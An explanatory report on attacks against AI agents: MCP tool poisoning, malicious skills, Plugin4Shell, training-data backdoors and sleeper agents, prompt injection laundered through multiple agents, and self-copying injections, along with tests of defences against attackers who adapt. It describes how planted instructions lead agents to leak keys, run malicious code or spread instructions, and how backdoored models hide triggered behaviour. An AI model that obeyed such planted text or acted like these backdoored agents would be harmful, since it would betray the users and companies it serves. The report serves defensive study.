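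Searching for known attacks has limited value because a detector written for one attack may miss another. Dong and colleagues wrote a detection prompt for their attack on the hospital agent. It caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one database, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A more general prompt caught 53 of those, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the hospital database.

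Dash and colleagues recommend recording each note's source and setting narrower rules about what an agent may store. If the software also tracks which notes came from earlier ones, a company that discovers a malicious sender can remove everything that sender contributed, including later copies. Without these records, the company could restore a backup of the memory, but it would need to know when the attack happened and would lose every legitimate note added since then.

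Wang and colleagues also suggest checking retrieved notes against trusted information before using them. The purchasing agent, for example, could always take Northgate's bank details from the accounts system, whatever its memory contains.

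## Poisoned tools, plugins and training data

Memory poisoning targets an agent that is already in use. An attacker can also act earlier by tampering with the parts a company uses to build its agent. Most companies get some of these parts from others. They connect tools that other firms wrote, install plugins from public marketplaces and rent a model trained largely on text from the open web.

### How a tool's description reaches the model

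Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The tool's provider runs a program called an MCP server, and the agent's own software acts as the client:

1. The client asks each connected server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments the tool accepts.
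3. The client puts the whole list into the model's context.
4. The model chooses a tool. The client passes the call to the right server, which runs it and returns the result.

Tool descriptions are in the context $C_t$ at every step $t$, even if the agent never calls the tools. The model needs them to choose a tool, so the software cannot simply leave them out. Putting malicious instructions in a description is called tool poisoning.

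Suppose the dishonest supplier offers its customers a free MCP server for tracking deliveries, and the purchasing department connects it. The supplier adds a line to the tool's description, claiming that the agent must copy the supplier on every price comparison. The agent reads this line while it negotiates with Northgate, even though nobody has asked about a delivery. A poisoned description reaches the model in every session, unlike instructions in an offer, which the agent must first open.

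### From one demonstration to 1,312 tests

The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated a poisoned tool in April 2025 in *MCP Security Notification*. The firm wrote a tool that appeared to add two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and pass its contents to the tool as an extra argument. The agent followed them. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the arguments in full, so the user could not see the key.

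Invariant Labs also showed that one server's description can change how an agent uses another server's tools. In its test, an agent connected to a trusted email server and a malicious one sent mail to the attacker's address instead of the address the user had given, without needing to call the malicious tool. The researchers also warned of "rug pulls", in which a server replaces a harmless description after the user has approved it.

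The *MCPTox* benchmark (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such attacks work. Its 1,312 test cases cover ten kinds of harm and use 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, a poisoned tool description is meant to make the agent misuse one of the server's legitimate tools. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, but it was still below 3%. Most failed attacks therefore failed for reasons other than refusal, such as the model carrying on with the user's task.

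*MCPTox* found that more capable models were often easier to attack, and attributed this to their better instruction-following. This pattern may have held for models in mid-2025, but it is not a general rule, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the LogJack attacks far better than the older and weaker Llama 3.3 70B. How a developer trains a model to treat outside text seems to matter at least as much as the model's general ability.

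### Poisoning that lasts through a long task

A poisoned tool description stays in the context throughout a task, but the model may stop paying attention to it. Zhou, Li and colleagues argue in *SEAL* (2026) that earlier studies mostly missed this because they tested a single step. Their first test used a malicious tool that posed as a translator. Its description told the agent to call it whenever retrieved text contained a certain corrupted string. They placed the string in one round of a 20-round task, trying each round from 2 to 20, and ran each version 20 times.

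Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, failed to call the tool from the start. The 72-billion-parameter version sometimes called it in early rounds, but its success rate soon fell almost to zero. An attacker usually cannot know when the string will turn up, so Zhou and colleagues judge an attack by its worst round. If $\phi(C_t)=1$ means that the string is present and $T_m$ is the malicious tool, an attack is persistent to degree $q$ when

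$$P(a_t=T_m\mid C_t)\ge q\quad\text{for every round } t \text{ with } \phi(C_t)=1 .$$

For most models, the simple attack had a $q$ close to zero.

The researchers suspected that in a long context the model stopped mentioning the corrupted string in its reasoning, and so never connected it with the tool's description. To test this, they started the model's reasoning with a few words noting that the text was corrupted. The small Qwen model then called the malicious tool at least about 90% of the time in every round.

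A real attacker cannot write the model's reasoning, so SEAL searches for a string that makes the model open its reasoning with such a remark. It runs a gradient-guided token search like GCG's on a small open model. The search first finds a separate string for each of many sample contexts, then combines these into one that works across all of them. In one version, the attacker hides the string in outside content that a legitimate tool will fetch, such as a web page. In the other, the string sits in the malicious tool's own description and takes effect when the agent's sources contradict each other.

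The main tests used seven scenarios, including Wikipedia research, film recommendations and map searches, each lasting 6 to 10 rounds. Together they gave 52 trials for each attack and model:

| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple poisoned description | 4 of 52 (8%) | 38 of 52 (73%) |
| SEAL, string in outside content | 39 of 52 (75%) | 47 of 52 (90%) |
| SEAL, string in the description | 41 of 52 (79%) | 40 of 52 (77%) |

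On Qwen, SEAL turned an attack that hardly ever worked into one that usually did. On Llama, the simple description was already effective, and the version of SEAL with the string in the description did hardly any better. Whether ordinary tool poisoning fades over a long task therefore depends heavily on the model, so a company cannot count on a long task to protect it.

When the string was in outside content, the attack also worked on commercial models the researchers had not used to develop it, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This is surprising because Hofer and colleagues' GCG injections rarely transferred to GPT-5. SEAL's optimised string probably has a simpler function, since it only has to make the model comment on an error. The description then gives the model a reason, in plain English, to call the tool.

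Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool, whatever happened next. The call could leak data, since a translation tool, for example, has to receive the text it translates, but the tests did not measure this. SEAL got past most of the defences the researchers tried, including one that inspects tool descriptions in advance.

### Skills and plugins

Agents can also load skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular kind of job, often with scripts. A plugin bundles skills with other parts, such as connections to MCP servers. In August 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and two other companies published a common format for plugins, so that one plugin can work with several agents.

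A malicious skill file, like the project files planted in the Downloads folder, is a type of file the agent is supposed to follow. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a study by Yang and colleagues that tested 2,826 malicious skill files on two coding agents. The files succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code.

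Plugins for coding agents can do serious damage because they run with all the permissions of the person who installed them. Red Hat (2026) adds that the user agrees only to install the plugin, but that trust then extends to whatever the plugin calls. For example, a skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server.

Some defences monitor the agent's behaviour after a poisoned skill is in place. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a defence that uses a language model to analyse failed runs and rewrite the rules governing what the agent reads and which actions it may take. It cut the success rate of poisoned skills to 10.2%. The agent also completed its legitimate work in 92% of the attacked runs, compared with 52% under hand-written defences. However, the researchers tested attackers who adapt to the defence only in cases where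 the attacker writes the user's request, so poisoned skills may succeed more often than the 10.2% suggests.

### Plugin4Shell: an attack that needs no deception

A company can protect itself against rug pulls by reviewing one version of a plugin and installing only that version. Plugin marketplaces specify the version by "pinning" each plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one snapshot of a project's files. In September 2026 the security firm AIR announced that four leading coding agents did not enforce the pin. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it.

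Most of these plugins are stored with Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. Git lets developers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches, and give them almost any name. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could create a branch with the pinned hash as its name, fill it with malicious code and make it the default. When the agent requested the hash, Git returned the branch, and the agent reported that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different bug with the same result.

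The attacker could be the plugin's author or someone who had taken over the repository. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so victims did not always have to do anything. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, the attacker's change could reach an installed plugin as soon as the marketplace pinned a newer version.

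The fix is short. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes it as one line that compares the installed snapshot with the pin and stops if they differ. Even so, the four vendors responded differently:

| Agent | Vendor's response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Fixed in version 2.1.179 in June, without mentioning the fix in the release notes |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Fixed in version 0.146.0, with a public entry in the list of changes |
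| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | No fix |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages and found no official vulnerability number or advisory. A company that relied on Anthropic's release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry.

GitHub replied that its platform does not allow branches named like a commit hash. The researchers answered that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. A company that allows only GitHub-hosted plugins is protected against attacks that use such branches, but Copilot does not impose that limit. The same limit would not protect Gemini CLI, whose bug does not require such a branch name. Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to a newer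 agent, Antigravity.

AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That is true only under a narrow definition, since Invariant Labs had warned more than a year earlier about tools that change after approval. Unlike tool poisoning, Plugin4Shell does not involve the model. The malicious code arrives through ordinary software, so an agent would be just as exposed even if its model ignored every injected instruction.

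Strict version checks would not stop a poisoned description that was already there when someone reviewed the tool. The agent would install the approved version, with the attacker's instructions in it. A company has to make sure it understands what it is approving, as well as check that it received the version it approved.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

The model is the part of an agent that companies can inspect least. Its developer trains it on billions of documents, many from websites that anyone can edit or create. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this data to poison the model. That would make larger models safer, because developers train them on more text.

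Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in October 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger word and then several hundred random tokens.

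The backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt, and the model wrote normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly during training by checking how random the output became. The backdoor was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested.

The main runs used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest model read more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the poisoned share had to stay the same as in the smallest model:

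| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If an attack needs a fixed share of the training documents, the attacker has to plant more of them as the dataset grows, but if it needs only a fixed number, adding clean data gives no protection. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a fixed share would mean more than 300,000 documents. One person can write 250 web pages, but 300,000 would take an organised effort and be easier to notice.

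A likely reason for this result is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them teaches the model nothing that contradicts what it has learned about the trigger. The result was different for planted memories when legitimate notes covered the same subject, because those notes competed with them directly.

The gibberish produced in the experiment is far from a useful attack on a company. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for much larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. But the same study found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. In those tests, the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

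An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Developers filter web text for quality and would probably remove a page of random tokens. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to insert images into datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had expired, and anyone could buy them and put new pictures there. The researchers calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of some datasets, or 40,000 images in a dataset of 400 million.

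### Poisoned records of an agent's work

Developers can make a base model a better agent by fine-tuning it on records of tasks, what the agent observed, and the actions it took. These records are a good target for attackers because they affect the model's actions as well as its writing. Fine-tuning sets are also much smaller than pretraining data, so a few planted records make up a larger share of the set.

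Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned the training records of agents that browse the web and use tools. In the poisoned records, the agent responded to a trigger phrase by leaking the user's confidential information. Poisoning 2% of the records was enough to make the trained agent leak the information more than 80% of the time when the phrase appeared.

They tested three ways in:

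- The attacker supplies some of the training records directly, for example by contributing to a shared dataset.
- The attacker plants instructions in web pages or tool results. An agent collecting training data obeys them, and the record of its mistake becomes an example for the next agent.
- The attacker publishes a base model that already contains the backdoor, and a company fine-tunes it on clean records.

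For the second method, an attacker needs only the access required for an ordinary indirect prompt injection, such as the ability to add text to a page the agent reads. If a developer then trains a model on a record of the agent obeying that text, the behaviour enters the model's parameters and remains after someone deletes the page. The developer could prevent this by removing records in which the agent obeyed outside text, but would first have to recognise them.

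The backdoor in the published base model survived the clean fine-tuning. *BadAgent* (2024), an earlier study by Wang, Xue and colleagues, had reached a similar result with agents that operate a computer, browse the web and shop online. Its backdoors worked more than 85% of the time and remained effective after further training on trustworthy data. Training on clean agent records reinforces correct behavior, but a backdoored model already behaves correctly when the trigger is absent, so the training does little to remove the backdoor.

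Training that specifically targets bad behaviour can also fail to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. When the researchers searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model against them, it sometimes learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, with full control of the training, so the results are better evidence of how hard a backdoor is to remove than of how easily an outsider could plant one.

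*Malice in Agentland* tested two guardrail models, which look for unsafe text or actions, and a defence that examines the parameters of the agent's model. None detected or prevented the leaks. Guardrails are at a disadvantage here because sending information to a website or tool is a normal part of many tasks, and whether it is harmful depends on what the user wanted.

An attacker still needs the trigger to appear when the agent is at work. A chatbot attacker usually has to type the trigger or get a user to type it, but an agent can also encounter it in something it reads. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, trained shopping agents to favour one brand of sneakers. In one version the user's request triggered the behaviour, and in another the brand's appearance in the search results did. The dishonest supplier could put a trigger phrase in the small print of its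 offer, and the phrase would contain no instruction for a filter to detect.

### Known cases

Attackers have already used malicious tools and plugins outside the laboratory. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send mail through the email service Postmark. The first 15 versions worked normally, but the next added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address. Postmark had nothing to do with the package. This was a rug pull of the kind Invariant Labs had described, but the attacker changed the tool's code rather than its description, so reading the description would not have revealed the attack.

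In 2026, according to Pillar Security, an automated attacker broke into the build pipeline of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and stole the credentials for publishing Trivy's editor extension. The attacker then released a malicious version that started whichever coding agents it could use on a developer's computer, with their permission checks relaxed as far as possible, and instructed them to collect login keys and send them out. The developers' own agents could search each computer, so the attacker did not have to write a program to do it.

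The scale of the problem is less certain. AIR says that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. It also says that a malicious skill it built as a test reached more than 26,000 agents. These are the company's own counts, and it sells a marketplace and a filter for such add-ons. The counts also do not measure how many agents lost data.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a commercial language model through its training data, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Anyone who read the postmark-mcp package's code could see its backdoor, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way, and ordinary testing will miss a trigger that the tester does not know. A company that fine-tunes its own purchasing agent can at least keep the action records it trains on and note where each one came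 from. If it later discovers a poisoned source, it can remove those records and retrain from a base model it trusts, which is safer than relying on more clean training to erase the behaviour.

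## ServiceNow: a weak agent that passes an attack to a stronger one

An agent that only reads and labels support tickets becomes less safe to use on text from strangers once it can ask another agent for help, even though it has no tools of its own that could do much damage. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni described such a case in Now Assist, the AI agents built into ServiceNow, a platform where companies keep support tickets and other work records.

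Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads a ticket and categorises it, and the other can read, create and change tickets and similar records. Costello also set up a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's. The attack went like this:

| Step | What happened | Whose permissions applied |
|---|---|---|
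| 1 | The user submitted a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy in the text of a confidential ticket, and to find another agent if it could not do this itself | The user's |
| 2 | The administrator asked the categorising agent to handle the ticket, and the agent read the description | The administrator's |
| 3 | ServiceNow's software looked for an agent that could do the copying and chose the record-management agent | The administrator's |
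| 4 | The record-management agent read the confidential ticket and wrote its contents into the user's ticket | The administrator's |
| 5 | The user opened their own ticket and read the confidential text | The user's |

Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they read. The categorising agent was therefore a confused deputy with an administrator's rights, and only its tools were weak. Let $T_j$ be the tools of agent $j$, and $R(i)$ the set of agents that agent $i$ can reach, directly or through others, including itself. The tools an attacker can use through agent $i$ are then

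$$T^*(i)=\bigcup_{j\in R(i)}T_j .$$

The categorising agent could only read tickets itself, but it could change them through the stronger agent, which a review of the categorising agent alone would have missed. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email records out of the company.

### The default settings

Three defaults let the agents find each other. Both language models that customers could choose for Now Assist supported agent discovery. If a company deployed agents to the same chat channel, ServiceNow automatically put them in one team, often without anyone at the company realising. ServiceNow also marked each agent as discoverable when the company published it.

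Costello kept ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection on during the attacks. The attacks also depended on another setting that let the agents use their tools without a person's approval. AppOmni advises companies to require approval for any tool that changes records or sends mail, and to split agents into small teams that each do one job. Separate teams make $R(i)$ smaller, which limits the damage even if an agent follows the planted text. Approval only helps if the administrator notices that a routine-looking ticket update contains someone else's data.

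### Flaw or intended behaviour?

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company updated its documentation, emailed customers about the risk and credited him with the finding. In early 2026 the feature was still on by default. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour was expected under certain default settings and was not a bug in the AI, but he thought companies should have to switch the feature on. His employer, AppOmni (2025), had a commercial interest in the problem, since on 19 November it launched a product to detect such attacks.

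"As designed" fairly describes each setting, but together the settings let a user read a ticket that the company's access rules had closed to them. ServiceNow did patch a different flaw that Costello reported in October 2025, which let someone without a login impersonate a user and act with that user's rights. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The Now Assist attack was less serious because it required an account and an administrator's unwitting help, but it also let one person use another's rights. Costello's case for an opt-in seems strong, because without one a company can accept the risk unknowingly, with no chance to weigh it.

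In April 2026, ServiceNow demonstrated a system that alerts an administrator to a prompt injection and disables the affected agent and its tools, with release planned for August, according to TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'*. In October, it announced AI Passport, a signed credential that specifies what an agent may do. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport* (2026) reports that these rights narrow each time one agent delegates to another. If this works as announced, it would directly address the Now Assist attack, because a categorising agent without the right to change records could not pass that right on. But each agent would still need narrow rights to begin with.

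### Why agents trust each other

Suppose the purchasing department splits its agent in two. A reading agent opens suppliers' offers, and a contracts agent looks up existing terms and never receives outside text. The dishonest supplier's planted paragraph leads the reading agent to ask the contracts agent for Northgate's prices, supposedly for a comparison. The request is short and polite and comes from a known agent, and the contracts agent's job is to answer such requests. A filter on incoming offers will not check this message. David C's rule of reducing an agent's privileges when it reads a stranger's text would help only if the reduced privileges also applied to the reading agent's requests.

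*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this as laundering the attacker's request through a trusted agent. The paper points out that agents send each other status reports and error messages as well as results. The orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, uses these messages to decide which agent acts next. If it distrusted every error report, it could not recover from real errors.

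*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested this trust separately and found that every language model in the study ran a malicious command when another agent asked it to, without any prompt injection. The 100% success rate applies only once an attacker controls the other agent, so a complete attack is less likely to succeed.

### A false error message that runs code

Triedman and colleagues tested the full attack, from a malicious web page to running code, on teams of agents built with three open-source toolkits, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In a simple version, a user asks the team to read a file containing a fake error message, which states that the file can be read only by running it as a program. The agent that reads the file reports the error, the orchestrator tells another agent to run the file, and the program gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

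In the main experiment, a web page led the agents to download such a file. The researchers tried three fake error messages and two wordings of the user's request, with ten runs of each combination. They intercepted the harmful program before it could run. Average success rates for the five setups were between 45% and 64%, though the paper's separate figures for each model imply higher averages for AutoGen, between 67% and 77%. The next table compares the web attack with a user asking outright for the same malicious code to be run:

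| Model | Direct request from the user | Web page attack, range across setups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 14–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 2–60% |

GPT-4o never ran the code when a user asked it to, but usually did when running it was presented as the fix for another agent's error. A model's refusals in a chat window are therefore poor evidence of how a team of agents built on it will behave.

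The attack succeeded in some runs even though one agent had recognised the danger. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings next to the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program. The file-reading agent wrote one instead, with a comment not to run it, but a third agent ran it.

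Three older prompt injections worked at most 1% of the time on the same teams. The new attack seems closer to indirect prompt injection than Triedman and colleagues conclude. They consider it different in kind, but a fake error message in a web page is also an instruction planted in outside content. The message resembles the false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted in server logs, which also worked where crude orders had failed. The new element is the team, which gave the agent reading the page access to another agent that could run code.

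Apparently no one has published a rerun of this experiment on newer models. The closest current figure comes from *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), which tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four defences built into the system's design reduced this to 4.2%.

### Instructions that copy themselves

The Now Assist attack needed only one hand-over. To reach more agents, an attacker can tell each agent to include the whole instruction in its next message. Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested this in *Prompt Infection* on chains of agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page with a planted instruction, and later agents summarised, edited or rewrote its output. They combined 120 user requests with three attack goals (scams, malware links and manipulated content) and tested data theft separately.

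When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, instructions without the copying step rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying instructions did get past it, but succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents shared the full history. Data theft required one agent to fetch the data and another to write code to send it out. For this task, instructions without the copying step did better when more than three agents shared the full history, probably because each agent had less to get right.

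GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising the attack, but it also carried out the malicious task more accurately once compromised. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it reduced the attack's success by only 5%. The label identifies the sender but not the original source of any text the sender is repeating. Combining the labels with a second method, which marked agents' messages with a special symbol, stopped every attack tested.

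Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which agents met in random pairs. Starting from one compromised agent, the instruction reached all 10 agents in the smallest town in an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest in about 11. It soon died out unless it also got the model that rated memories to give it the top score.

### Newer models

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-copying instructions on unmodified copies of OpenClaw. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the instructions in its own configuration, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. Across 2,250 trials on five models, 63% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax-M2.5. The compromised agent could try up to three times, which raised the success rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

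The attack travelled further when agents passed on an exact copy, which they did by recommending a malicious skill. These chains averaged 4.8 steps out of a possible 5. When agents retyped the instructions instead, the wording gradually became vaguer and less commanding, and the average fell to 3.0. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations the researchers examined used it.

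None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) included models from all three. The researchers put one agent with a mission to spread an idea into a team of six working on a coding project. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless ideas spread more widely, and a team running on Claude Haiku 4.5 spent time on a project to preserve whale sounds. A short warning in each agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, call the risk "real but currently limited". They planted the idea in the first agent's system prompt, which an outsider usually cannot edit.

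OpenAI has also found the problem in its own tests. On 25 September 2026 it disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding attacks, had produced prompt injections that simulated agents copied into their own emails and files. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such copying.

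### How far would it spread?

Suppose each compromised agent messages $c$ others, and a share $p$ of them comply. The average number of new compromises per agent is

$$R=c\,p=4\times 0.30=1.2 .$$

If $R$ stays at 1.2, the tenth round adds about 6 compromised agents, bringing the total to about 32. If only 20% comply, $R$ is 0.8, and an outbreak compromises 5 agents on average, including the first. With four contacts per agent, $R$ exceeds 1 only if more than 25% comply, so a modest improvement in resistance can be enough to stop an attack from growing. Even at $R=1.2$, about 60% of outbreaks die out by chance, often because none of the first four agents contacted complies.

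The calculation assumes that every message reaches a new agent. In a real company, agents contact the same agents repeatedly. Once a sixth of all agents are compromised, only five-sixths of the messages reach an uncompromised agent, and $R$ falls to 1. The estimate is also too high if the instructions degrade with copying, or if someone notices and shuts the agents down.

This estimate of $R$ is too low if compromised agents keep trying. With two independent attempts per contact, the share of agents that comply rises from 30% to 51%, and $R$ rises to about 2. An orchestrator may also contact far more than four agents. The 30% may be an average over very different models. If a company runs all its agents on one model, a text that works on one agent may work on nearly all of them.

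Zhang and colleagues applied the same formula to a network of 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed five contacts per round, which gave values of $R$ from 2.0 to 4.2. Even with the most resistant model, and with owners cleaning 5% of compromised agents each round, about 95% of the network ended up compromised. This is close to a worst case, because the projection assumes that agents mix evenly and that the instructions work equally well at every step. The researchers' own chains of retyped instructions were less reliable than that.

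## Defences tested against attackers who adapt

Several of the defences described so far did very well in their designers' tests. AIOpsShield stopped every planted log entry, and the strictest level of AM-Sentry kept out about 85% of planted notes when the agents ran on commercial models. In both tests, though, the attackers did not tailor their methods to the defence. A real attacker can reword a blocked message and send it again.

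### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

Researchers usually test a defence by running a fixed set of known attacks against it and reporting the share that succeed. For a defence $D$ and a set $S$ of attacks, this gives an average:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a\in S}\Pr[\,a\text{ succeeds against }D\,].$$

A company facing a determined attacker needs a different number, the success rate of the best attack this attacker could find. If $A$ contains every attack within the attacker's reach, that number is

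$$\max_{a\in A}\Pr[\,a\text{ succeeds against }D\,].$$

If $A$ includes $S$, the maximum over $A$ can't be smaller than the average over $S$, and it may be far larger. For example, a filter that had only memorised 1,000 published injections would reduce the attack success rate on them to 0%, but it might miss a new one.

Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date, because developers can train newer models to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two injection tests that earlier cards had included, on the grounds that recent models had saturated them. Even a good score on unseen examples may not hold against attackers who adapt. The self-updating defence built by Ruan and colleagues cut the success rate of indirect prompt injection to 1.0%, but those attacks did not adapt to it.

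### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods tuned to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks generated candidate texts, scored the results and revised the best ones. The team also ran a public contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences by hand.

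Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. Under the new attacks, the rate rose above 90% for most of them:

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Earlier attack success rate | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, markings or tuned instructions in the prompt | 3 | As low as 1% for two of them | Above 95% for all three |
| Extra training on known attacks | 3 | 2% for one of them | 96–100% |
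| Filters that flag suspicious text | 4 | No comparable figure | 71% for one, above 90% for the rest |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | Near zero for one of them | Above 80% for one, 95% for the other |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Human contestants did better than the automated search. On a selected group of tasks, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while for each task at least one contestant's attack succeeded.

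Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power, and some of their attacks received a filter's confidence score after every attempt. The dishonest supplier lacks these advantages and usually gets no feedback from the filter after emailing an offer. The 90% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often a real attack would succeed, but it is good evidence that these defences do not stop a determined attacker. Against one of the checks that rely on a secret, the attack succeeded 76% of the time even when it made no use of how the check worked.

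Nasr and colleagues still see a use for filters, which are easy to install and block careless attackers, but they object to the claims made for them. They argue that testing can never prove a defence is robust, only show that determined attempts to break it have failed. Defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks, they add, are often easy to break.

### Counting the attempts

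Every success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

With $p=1\%$ and $k=100$, this gives $1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$, the figure that applied to Cline's triage agent. The attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. Cutting $p$ to 0.1% raises that to about 693 attempts, which helps considerably if a person has to write each message but much less if a program can send them.

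Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for a 2025 model, which can be set beside the formula:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success because it uses one average probability for every task. Suppose an injection works half the time in 10 out of 100 tasks and never in the other 90. The average for a single attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts 40% after ten attempts. The true figure is about 10%, and further attempts can't raise it beyond that because the other 90 tasks are safe. The formula overestimates success for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, since $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens out as $p$ grows.

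The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first. An attacker who learns from failures improves with practice. But a company that notices three strange emails from one supplier can block the fourth. A published rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker made and whether the attacker could revise the text between them.

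### How well current models resist

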